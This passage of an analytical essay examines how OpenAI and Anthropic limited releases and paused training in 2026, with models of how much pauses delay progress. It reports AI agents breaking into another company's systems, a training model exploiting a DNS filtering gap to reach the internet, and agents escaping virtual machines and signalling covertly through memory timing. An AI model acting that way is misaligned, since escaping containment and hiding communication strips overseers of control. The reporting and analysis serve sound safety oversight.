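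With Mythos, Anthropic lifted the limit on access first, although limits on use are probably easier to lift. It opened a model of this class to everyone within nine weeks but kept the filters for ordinary customers. In October it expanded a programme that lets security professionals apply for looser filters. This order makes sense if most of the danger lies in a few functions, because a developer that can block those functions can sell the rest.

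### A limit that Anthropic did not choose

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the US government's orders. The dispute involved a technique that amounted to asking the model to fix code, which could reveal security flaws. Anthropic's defenders replied that the technique revealed only minor flaws, so that people could repair them, and that competitors' models did the same.

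Anthropic apologised to customers in a notice on its launch page, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. It later restored access, and the page now carries notices of both the suspension and the return.

In April, Anthropic had chosen what to withhold and could plan its business around the delay. In June, customers lost a product they were already using, and Anthropic couldn't restore it just by deciding that its safeguards were good enough. A government order like this can stop a release that the developer wants to continue, but it is little evidence of how long the developer would hold back by choice. The order was also no more permanent than the voluntary limit, since a government can reverse its decision too.

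### What the delay cost

In October, Amodei gave his own account of the Mythos delay in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to the controversy over a draft AI safety bill that the company had been promoting. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was holding back Mythos-class models from February until June, which he thought had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

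The cost is plausible, since competitors keep improving their models while a developer waits. But Amodei gave no monetary estimate, and he was defending the company's record. He also counted from February, when Anthropic first had the models, but the public limit began in April. A finished model normally needs some weeks of testing before release, so only part of those four months was extra delay.

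Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for the industry. He says this works only if the company is at the frontier. A company that believes this can give up some of its lead to be cautious, but it has a reason to lift a limit before the lead runs out. If competitors are four months behind, it can wait roughly four months at most.

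### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. It judged that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber capabilities in its safety policy. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI released the model to other customers with safeguards that block advanced cyber requests.

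When OpenAI announced the limit in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, it also said that it planned to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Customers therefore had no reason to think the limit was permanent, though they could not know how far or how fast OpenAI would relax it.

OpenAI treated the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, differently. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A filter on cyber questions would not fix this, because the problem arose while the model was doing permitted work. OpenAI could still train the model further and release it later, under the same name or another. While holding Astra back, it released another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Sol.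 In November, Anthropic was also holding back general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse.

### Why a withheld model is seldom a step untaken

A developer that withholds a finished model has usually already taken the capability step by training it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Before allowing this, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. It had not held such a review before internal use of any earlier model. Its later report describes problems it found in its safety processes after internal use had begun, and some troubling actions by early versions.

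Internal use can also speed up the next capability step. Anthropic employees informally estimated that Mythos made the company's research around four times as fast, while another estimate put the speedup at about one and a half times. Both estimates are rough, but even the lower speedup would help a developer keep advancing while selling nothing.

Developers can build a successor from a withheld model by putting its base model through more RL training or by using its output to train other models. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on data that other models had generated. A limit on release also doesn't stop a developer from building a larger model. OpenAI described GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, about seven months after it released the full GPT-2.

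How much a release limit achieves therefore depends on the danger. It helps stop criminals from using a model to attack hospitals, provided nobody steals the model. It does less about the risk that the model will act against its developer's wishes, or help build a successor that nobody can control, because much of that risk is already present inside the company. Withholding the model may even make that risk harder for outsiders to notice, since fewer of them can test it.

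### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In 2019, OpenAI made its decisions about releasing GPT-2 case by case, partly based on other groups' ability to copy the model. In April 2025, it wrote a similar consideration into its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. Under the framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

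To use the clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering them, and keep them more protective than the rival's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI normally requires a filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. A rival then releases an equally capable model whose filter stops only 50 per cent. OpenAI could accept a filter that stops 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Whether the clause allows this depends on the judgement about overall risk. OpenAI could argue that weakening its own filter adds little risk because attackers will use the rival's model anyway. That argument becomes easier to make as the rival's safeguards get weaker.

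A reasonable argument for the clause is that a strict filter inconveniences honest users and protects nobody if every attacker has an equally good alternative. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is expensive, hard to obtain or slightly less capable, because many attackers would still prefer OpenAI's. It is weaker still for models that might escape control, as is Anthropic's argument about careless rivals.

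The clause makes the limit on OpenAI depend on its least careful competitor. Its best feature is the duty to announce any change, which would let outsiders see that OpenAI had used the clause and challenge its reasons. But OpenAI decides whether the other conditions have been met.

### Scoring companies on their promises

Several researchers have tried to measure systematically whether AI companies do what they say. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations.

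The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched material the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two of them independently scored every company on every question, 480 judgements in all. The two agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, while Apple came last with 13.3. Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average for this measure as 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company met more than two of the three requirements.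 Even if the other five companies all met two, the average would be just under 21 per cent.

The scores didn't always reflect effort. Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on marking AI-made sound and images, partly because those that made no such products passed automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company that protected its models well but didn't disclose this, perhaps for security reasons, scored zero.

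None of the 30 questions was about whether a company had stopped anything. Companies made a more relevant promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where they agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, eight of which had failed to publish the safety frameworks they had also promised. Outsiders can't tell when one of these companies should stop if it hasn't published its thresholds.

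In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies did publish against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored only 54 per cent. The researchers found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word.

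### What the scores can predict

Anthropic's top score came in December 2025, and two months later the company withdrew its promise to pause training. Stelling and colleagues judged the quality of a text that Anthropic could replace, so the score didn't measure whether the promise would last. One case can't show that such scores are useless. Anthropic's high score would have been a better guide to how openly it made the change, since it published the new policy and its reasons.

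Scores for conduct have a different weakness, because most of the White House commitments cost little compared with giving up a model. A large company spends very little to set up a reward scheme for people who report flaws, and its managers may want one anyway. A company that reliably keeps such commitments may be well organised and attentive to public opinion, both of which would help it keep a harder promise. But nobody has tested whether high scorers stick to a pause for longer when it would cost them billions, and developers have stopped too rarely for anyone to test it.

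The scoring method would also need to change. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit only if it had published evidence of doing what it promised. If a company promises not to train a model, one would expect silence whether it is keeping its word or training in secret.

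## What did the training pauses of 2026 stop, and what ended them?

A developer that withholds a finished model can still train its successor. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training, in most cases after their models had done something unauthorised during a test or training run. Some of the six pauses in the table overlapped, and the last was still under way in early December.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | Length | Who judged |
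|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Its agents broke into another company's systems | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research | Other research | New security controls, checked task by task | Different for each task | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, August | The break-in, and signs that its next model was a critical cyber risk | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training, tests, sales | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | Two weeks | OpenAI |
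| OpenAI, largest RL run | The same | The start of that run | Smaller-scale training, tests, sales | More evidence that models behave as intended | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions by Claude models in cyber tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | Other training, sales | None reported for the training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, tests and tool use of the most capable models | Sales, work on weaker models, security tests | Gap closed and further security tests run | 11 days | OpenAI |
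| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | RL training, research, sales | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its safeguards | Until January at the earliest | Anthropic |

### OpenAI's stops in July and August

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

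This stop had no single end date. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had soon restored a limited, safer way of running code and then decided task by task what could resume. Many tasks involving Astra, its next flagship model, had yet to move to better-protected systems. Safety work and alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, went first.

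In the same post, OpenAI announced the two-week halt of RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. It said it halted training because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. During the halt, it strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring.

OpenAI described the halt in the past tense and gave no start or end date. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company "is pausing" some work, so readers could easily have thought the two-week halt was still ahead when most or all of it was over. A good deal of work also continued during the halt, and OpenAI wrote in September that it "did not halt all research".

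OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It wanted to study smaller runs, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It did not say how much evidence would be enough, and almost any successful experiment would provide more evidence. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the hold ended on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

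### Anthropic's summer pause

On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. At the end of the month, it disclosed that it had paused some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents made public in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

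Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. This doesn't strictly contradict its 14 August statement that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, because a company can pause its riskiest environments and keep training the same model in safer ones. But if the pause began when the incidents became public, it was almost certainly in effect on 14 August. Anthropic would then have been saying that a pause was unnecessary while some of its training was paused.

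Anthropic did set formal conditions for part of its response. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, gave pretraining researchers security work, and stopped developing new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job. The criteria applied to staff, not to the RL environments. Nolan dates the engineers' move to April, months before the incidents became public, so it can't simply be counted as work given up for the summer pause.

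### OpenAI's September pause

In September, one of OpenAI's models was training to find information about a particular person using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use, and contacted a public chatbot. It sent a simple question about France and then 18 more requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The automatic shut-off failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving an alert or pausing the work applied here, staff missed it by two hours.

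The incident happened on 20 September, the date given in OpenAI's own post on X, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. NDTV gives 2 September, probably because the zero was dropped from 20. The earlier date would make the pause, which ended on 1 October, 29 days long instead of 11.

Most of the work may have stopped for slightly less than 11 days, because OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, pretraining could have continued, because a model in pretraining uses no tools. OpenAI's announcement of the restart fits that reading, since it mentions RL training and inference but not pretraining. OpenAI also still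 used some of its strongest models during the pause to attack its own research systems.

OpenAI set two conditions for resuming. It had to have "validated that the gap is resolved" and "performed additional red-teaming", which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. The second condition did not specify what result would be good enough.

In the attacks, agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers that separate a program from the real one. They signaled to one another by changing how quickly data loaded from a processor's memory. In a statement that The Tribune carried, OpenAI acknowledged that some of the weaknesses let the agents reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. It said the tests had revealed no easy way for the agents to get online undetected by its monitoring.

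That is a lower standard than finding no route, and OpenAI stated it publicly only after the restart, in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October. A lower standard is defensible, since every large computer system has flaws and monitoring offers a second chance to catch an escape. But in September the monitoring raised an alert, and the model stayed online for hours because nobody responded quickly enough.

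OpenAI judged for itself that it could resume. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These are all internal bodies. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year but had not verified the fixes for them, according to The Straits Times.

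Two restrictions outlasted the pause. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would never resume training the model involved, even though its training had correctly penalised the escape. Of all the stops in 2026, this comes closest to a final one, but it applies to only one model, and OpenAI can still train others like it. OpenAI also decided to train frontier models without live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those safeguards would be.

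### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is unusual because nothing had gone wrong. According to Lotz, Amodei called the decision proactive and said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator, had asked the industry for this after the summer pauses, writing "Next time let's do it proactively".

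Anthropic put off the run until "at least January" and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied, so it could keep its word by starting in January or by waiting until June. Outsiders could be sure it had broken its word only if it started before January, because they cannot know whether the company is really satisfied.

The delay covers only pretraining, so RL training of existing models can continue. Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release, but its researchers may already be working with them.

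Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in capability research is meant to slow this kind of internal use. Amodei presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The wait is a real change, since Anthropic took only 24 hours to check Claude Mythos Preview before its staff began using it widely.

The wait probably slows research by much less than two weeks per model. Suppose a new model lets researchers work s times as fast as the previous one did. During the wait they still do 14 days of work at the old speed, which the new model would have let them do in 14/s days. The wait therefore costs

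14 × (1 − 1/s) days.

The company loses just under five days if the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, and ten and a half days if it makes research four times as fast. A company that trained four such models in a year would lose about 19 days in the first case and 42 in the second.

The time lost grows with the speed-up, as it should under a limit on recursive self-improvement, but it can never exceed 14 days per model. Even a model that made research 100 times as fast would be available after two weeks. Anthropic also decides which models are advanced enough to need the wait. The wait may be more useful as time to test a model before relying on it, because two weeks of testing could uncover a serious problem even if the delay barely slows the company.

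### How much later does the work finish?

A developer that pauses for six weeks may finish less than six weeks late if it keeps receiving new chips during the pause and works faster when it resumes.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives a model that can be used to estimate the effect. It covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan assumes that getting from the first to the second takes 18 months at full speed, and that a developer's computing power doubles every six months. He also assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of research. The research speed a developer gets from its chips therefore doubles every 12 months, a growth rate g of ln 2/12, or about 0.058 per month.

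Let T be the planned duration. Without a pause, the developer's chips contribute (e^(gT) − 1)/g units of research effort between month 0 and month T. If the developer stops for the first d months, it must fit the same effort between month d and a later finishing date T′, when the total is (e^(gT′) − e^(gd))/g. Setting the two equal gives

e^(gT′) = e^(gd) + e^(gT) − 1.

In Gan's model, stronger AI systems also speed up research. That doesn't change the formula, because the developer passes through the same capability levels either way.

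For a delay of a month and a half, roughly from mid-November to the start of January, d is 1.5. Then e^(gd) is about 1.09 and e^(gT) about 2.83, so e^(gT′) is 2.92 and T′ is a little over 18.5 months. The pause delays the end by only about half a month because it comes at the beginning, when the developer has the fewest chips. By the end, its chips let it work 2.8 times as fast, so it makes up much of the lost work quickly.

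A pause delays the end more if it begins later. The same month-and-a-half pause would delay the end by about 0.9 months if it began halfway through the 18 months, and by about 1.4 months if it began six weeks before the planned finish. A longer pause at the start would delay the end by about 2.4 months if it lasted six months, and by about 5.2 months if it lasted a year.

This is only an illustration, because Gan's equations describe a developer that halts all capabilities research, and Anthropic delayed only pretraining. Its staff could continue RL training and use the extra weeks to design a better run, which might shrink the delay to almost nothing. But a pretraining run is one large job rather than a steady flow of research. Suppose it would have taken 90 days. After six weeks of growth at Gan's rate, Anthropic would have 19 per cent more chips, and if it could use them all efficiently,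 the run would take about 76 days. Counting the six-week wait, the model would be ready about a month late. A month is the better estimate if progress depends mainly on having a new base model.

The result also depends on chips continuing to arrive during the pause. A developer that stopped buying them would lose the whole month and a half.

### Restraint at a real cost, or short stops that changed little?

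On one reading of this record, two companies in a close race repeatedly held themselves back. OpenAI halted RL training twice between 20 July and 1 October, stopping it for the affected models on about 25 of the 73 days. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

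OpenAI's new monitoring continues to use computing power after training resumes. The company estimated that it uses about 20 per cent as much as the work being monitored. If a fixed set of chips does both jobs, a sixth of their capacity goes to monitoring. Over a year, that is two months' worth of capacity, more than twice what would be lost in 25 days of pauses, though only for the work that OpenAI monitors. A company that only wanted to look cautious could have done so with less computing power.

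The same 25 days also support the less favourable reading. Even if both halts had come at the start of Gan's 18 months and had stopped all capabilities research, they would have delayed the end by about nine days. The actual halts were narrower. Axios wrote of both companies that "neither is stopping", and OpenAI released Astra in September, within weeks of its August pause.

The pauses may also have benefited the companies in ways that partly offset what they lost. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered OpenAI's August effort legitimate but argued that without it the company would have lost even more researchers. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Nolan describes them as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. The pauses could still have been sincere, but a pause that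 helps a company keep its staff and reassure investors is weak evidence that the company would pause without those benefits.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions in ways that are hard to see. That would make it difficult to infer the company's intentions from any single pause.

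The two readings partly concern different questions. A pause can be very expensive for a company and still barely delay its next capability step, because moving engineers and rebuilding computer systems costs a lot even when most research continues. The evidence that the pauses were expensive is fairly good, although it comes mainly from the companies, which have not given a total. The evidence that the pauses substantially delayed more capable models is much weaker. To show such a delay, a company would have to publish the schedule it had before the pause and compare it with what happened.

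A short pause isn't necessarily bad. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay. If a repair takes 11 days, stopping for six months adds little safety unless the company uses the extra time for something else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing and that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

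By Toner's standard, OpenAI paused too briefly in August or looked for the wrong problems. It judged its safeguards good enough and lifted the hold on its largest RL run on 28 August. Twenty-three days later, a model in training reached the internet through a gap that OpenAI's checks had missed.

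## Can a developer know that a pause will be the last?

If OpenAI had announced when it lifted that hold on 28 August that it would not need to pause again, it could have been sincere and still have been wrong within a month. A penalty for breaking the promise wouldn't have helped, because the company didn't know about the gap.

A developer can test whether it has repaired a flaw, but if it says it will need no further pause, it is predicting that its safety work will be good enough for models nobody has built yet. OpenAI doesn't claim to know this about its own work. It wrote in September that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

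Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific in a 22 November essay, described in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He measures pretraining partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that new capabilities may appear when models reach 0.68 to 0.70, and that he doesn't know what they would be. The range is an extrapolation, so they may appear at other scores or not at all. But a company can't be sure that its safeguards will contain its next models if it doesn't know what those models will be able to do.

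Anthropic sounded more confident in August when, according to Axios, it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If read as a forecast of uninterrupted training, that argument was wrong by November, when Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

Gan's paper, whose growth model gave the earlier estimates of how much a pause delays development, is mainly about a regulator who wants to make two promises at once. The first is that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a fixed level. The second is that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a fixed number of months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. A developer that says "we will pause for a year at most, and then it will be safe to go on" makes much the same promises.

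Whether anyone can keep both depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from later models, which nobody has measured. A short delay greatly reduces that danger if the research is productive, but if it is weak, staying under the ceiling could take years.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He describes the danger with a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later hazard rate by e^(−S). Adding 0.69 to S therefore halves the hazard rate.

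His scenario covers the same 18 months of full-speed development, ending with AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The deadline allows another 12 months, so the developer has 30 months in all. The calculation then takes four steps.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in operation. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 94 per cent. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or just under 5 per cent, so the hazard is about 57 times the ceiling.
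2. Safety research has to reduce the hazard by that factor. The natural logarithm of 57 is about 4.05, so S must reach 4.05, which is about 5.8 halvings.
3. A developer that spends its usual 5 per cent of computing power on safety removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard each month. Spending all of it makes the research only 2.74 times as fast, because returns diminish. S then grows by 0.236 a month, and each halving takes 2.9 months. Reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.
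4. That fits into 30 months. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34.4 months and miss the deadline. The break-even point is 17.2/30, or about 0.57 of the assumed productivity.

In general, the time T that the developer needs satisfies

T ≥ ln(h/c) / (a × r),

where h is the final model's unprotected hazard, c the ceiling, a the productivity relative to the assumed value, and r the fastest rate at which S can grow at that assumed value. Changing the order of the work or adding pauses can't get around this minimum. A regulator who can't rule out a productivity below 0.57 can't honestly promise both the ceiling and the deadline.

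A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough either, because the calculation assumes that all computing power goes to safety for the whole 30 months, leaving none for building the models. Gan's workable plan needs 0.69. In that plan, the developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 per cent of it, and safety research gets the rest. The year-long pause at the start is the last one, but customers receive nothing until month 30. Gan leaves open whether any plan would work with a productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

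A developer could instead slow down whenever the hazard reached the ceiling. In Gan's scenario, this causes a delay of 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. A developer that doesn't know the productivity can't say at the outset how long it will have to stop in total.

The plan with a single early pause also depends on safety knowledge from today's models still applying to much stronger ones. Gan tests a case in which half of that knowledge is lost as models advance, and stronger models make safety research three times as productive. The best time for a single year-long pause then moves from the start to the tenth month. A developer that had already paused at the start might have good reason to pause again.

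### How much weight can the 0.57 bear?

The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes an 18-month period in which full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover, which good regulation might reduce to about 40 per cent. It offers these figures "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty about both the speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan likewise calls the figures judgments rather than estimates.

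The assumed productivity is even less direct. Gan infers it from an AI Futures Project example by treating the fall from 75 to 40 per cent as the effect of a 12-month pause, which the project did not say. The 0.57 is a fraction of that inferred number.

The paper is also a preprint. Gan reports using Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. The simulations are hard for a reader to verify, but any reader can repeat the four steps with a calculator.

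Gan finds that the result changes little when he varies some of the inputs. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.50. It stays the same if the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 per cent, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 10 per cent and keeps the ceiling at 0.0492 would need a productivity of only about 0.21. The promise is therefore much easier to make for people who already thought the danger was modest.

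### What the number of pauses suggests

A cruder way to estimate the chance of another pause is to count the previous ones. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described the September pause as OpenAI's second in three months. If pauses came independently at that constant rate, the expected number in the next six months would be four, and the chance of having none would be e^(−4), or about 2 per cent.

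Two pauses are very little evidence for estimating how often pauses happen. If the true rate were one every three months, a three-month period would contain two or more about a quarter of the time, and the chance of none in the next six months would be 14 per cent. The estimate also depends on the period chosen, and these three months begin at about the time the trouble started. The August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If the two pauses are counted over the whole year to September, the chance of none in the next six months is 37 per cent.

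OpenAI does not seem to have paused training again in October or November. Even at the higher rate, two months without a pause would happen about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the rate has fallen. OpenAI said in September that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

Repairs could make security incidents less frequent. After the July break-in, OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights, Help Net Security reported. OpenAI also decided to train frontier models without live internet access, which should make a repeat of the September incident less likely. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

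OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. More capable models may also arrive sooner. UNN reports that METR found Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI.

Better detection could also lead to more pauses, even if the models' behaviour didn't get worse. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Most of that activity evidently didn't lead to a separate pause.

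The number of pauses depends on how many serious incidents happen, how many the company notices, and how often it stops when it notices one. Suppose a company has ten incidents in half a year, notices four and pauses for two. After improving its security and monitoring, it has eight incidents, notices six and pauses for three. It is now safer but pauses more often. A company under pressure from shareholders could have no pauses by carrying on after every incident. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of these efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

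A long quiet period wouldn't show that no more pauses will be needed, either. In Gan's scenario, a developer working at full speed stays below the ceiling for the first 13 of 18 months, but three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. Someone who judged by the first year would wrongly conclude that the developer no longer needed to pause.

### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much delay would be enough. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He still wants developers to slow down. According to Gan's summary of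 his September essay, Amodei thought that slower progress could give developers a year or two for safety work, and that today's models make this work far more productive than it was a few years ago.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. In August the AI Futures Project had estimated that the United States could slow down alone for about a year before China caught up, while an international agreement might allow a slowdown of years or even decades. Lifland therefore thinks such an agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States would probably be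 enough, though he acknowledges that Amodei doesn't explicitly say so. Amodei's plan also includes coordination with China.

Neither of them defines how small "very small" is. The AI Futures Project gives 1 per cent a month as an example limit but calls it enormously high, and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

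Gan's formula for a pause at the start can show how two people who agree on almost everything else could reach very different conclusions. The table gives the length of a single pause that would reduce a 75 per cent risk to 10 per cent if the developer then resumed its original path at its original speed.

| Productivity of safety research | Pause if safety gets 5% of computing power | Pause if safety gets all of it |
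|---|---|---|
| Twice Gan's assumed value | 16 months | 6 months |
| Gan's assumed value | 33 months | 11 months |
| Half Gan's assumed value | 76 months | 24 months |

The answers range from half a year to more than six years. Amodei's year or two is plausible if safety research is productive or gets most of the computing power, and Lifland's many years are plausible if neither is true. The weaknesses in Gan's inputs all carry over to the individual figures, and a target stricter than 10 per cent would lengthen every pause. Waiting alone cannot meet some targets, because the existing model stays in use and could escape control. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes and gets 5 per cent of computing power, even a very long pause would leave a risk of almost 3 per cent.

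Anthropic has slowed down only a little so far by either standard. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay set progress back by only two or three days, because other research continued, though he suspects that this is slightly too low. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. But if Amodei is right that safety work needs an extra year or two, Anthropic will have to slow down again, and he has said that it may lengthen the 14-day wait.

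Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

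## How can outsiders tell that a developer has stopped?

Any slowdown of the kind Amodei or Lifland wants depends on outsiders being able to check it, but at present they mostly can't. When OpenAI or Anthropic announces a pause, nearly everything the public knows about it comes from the company.

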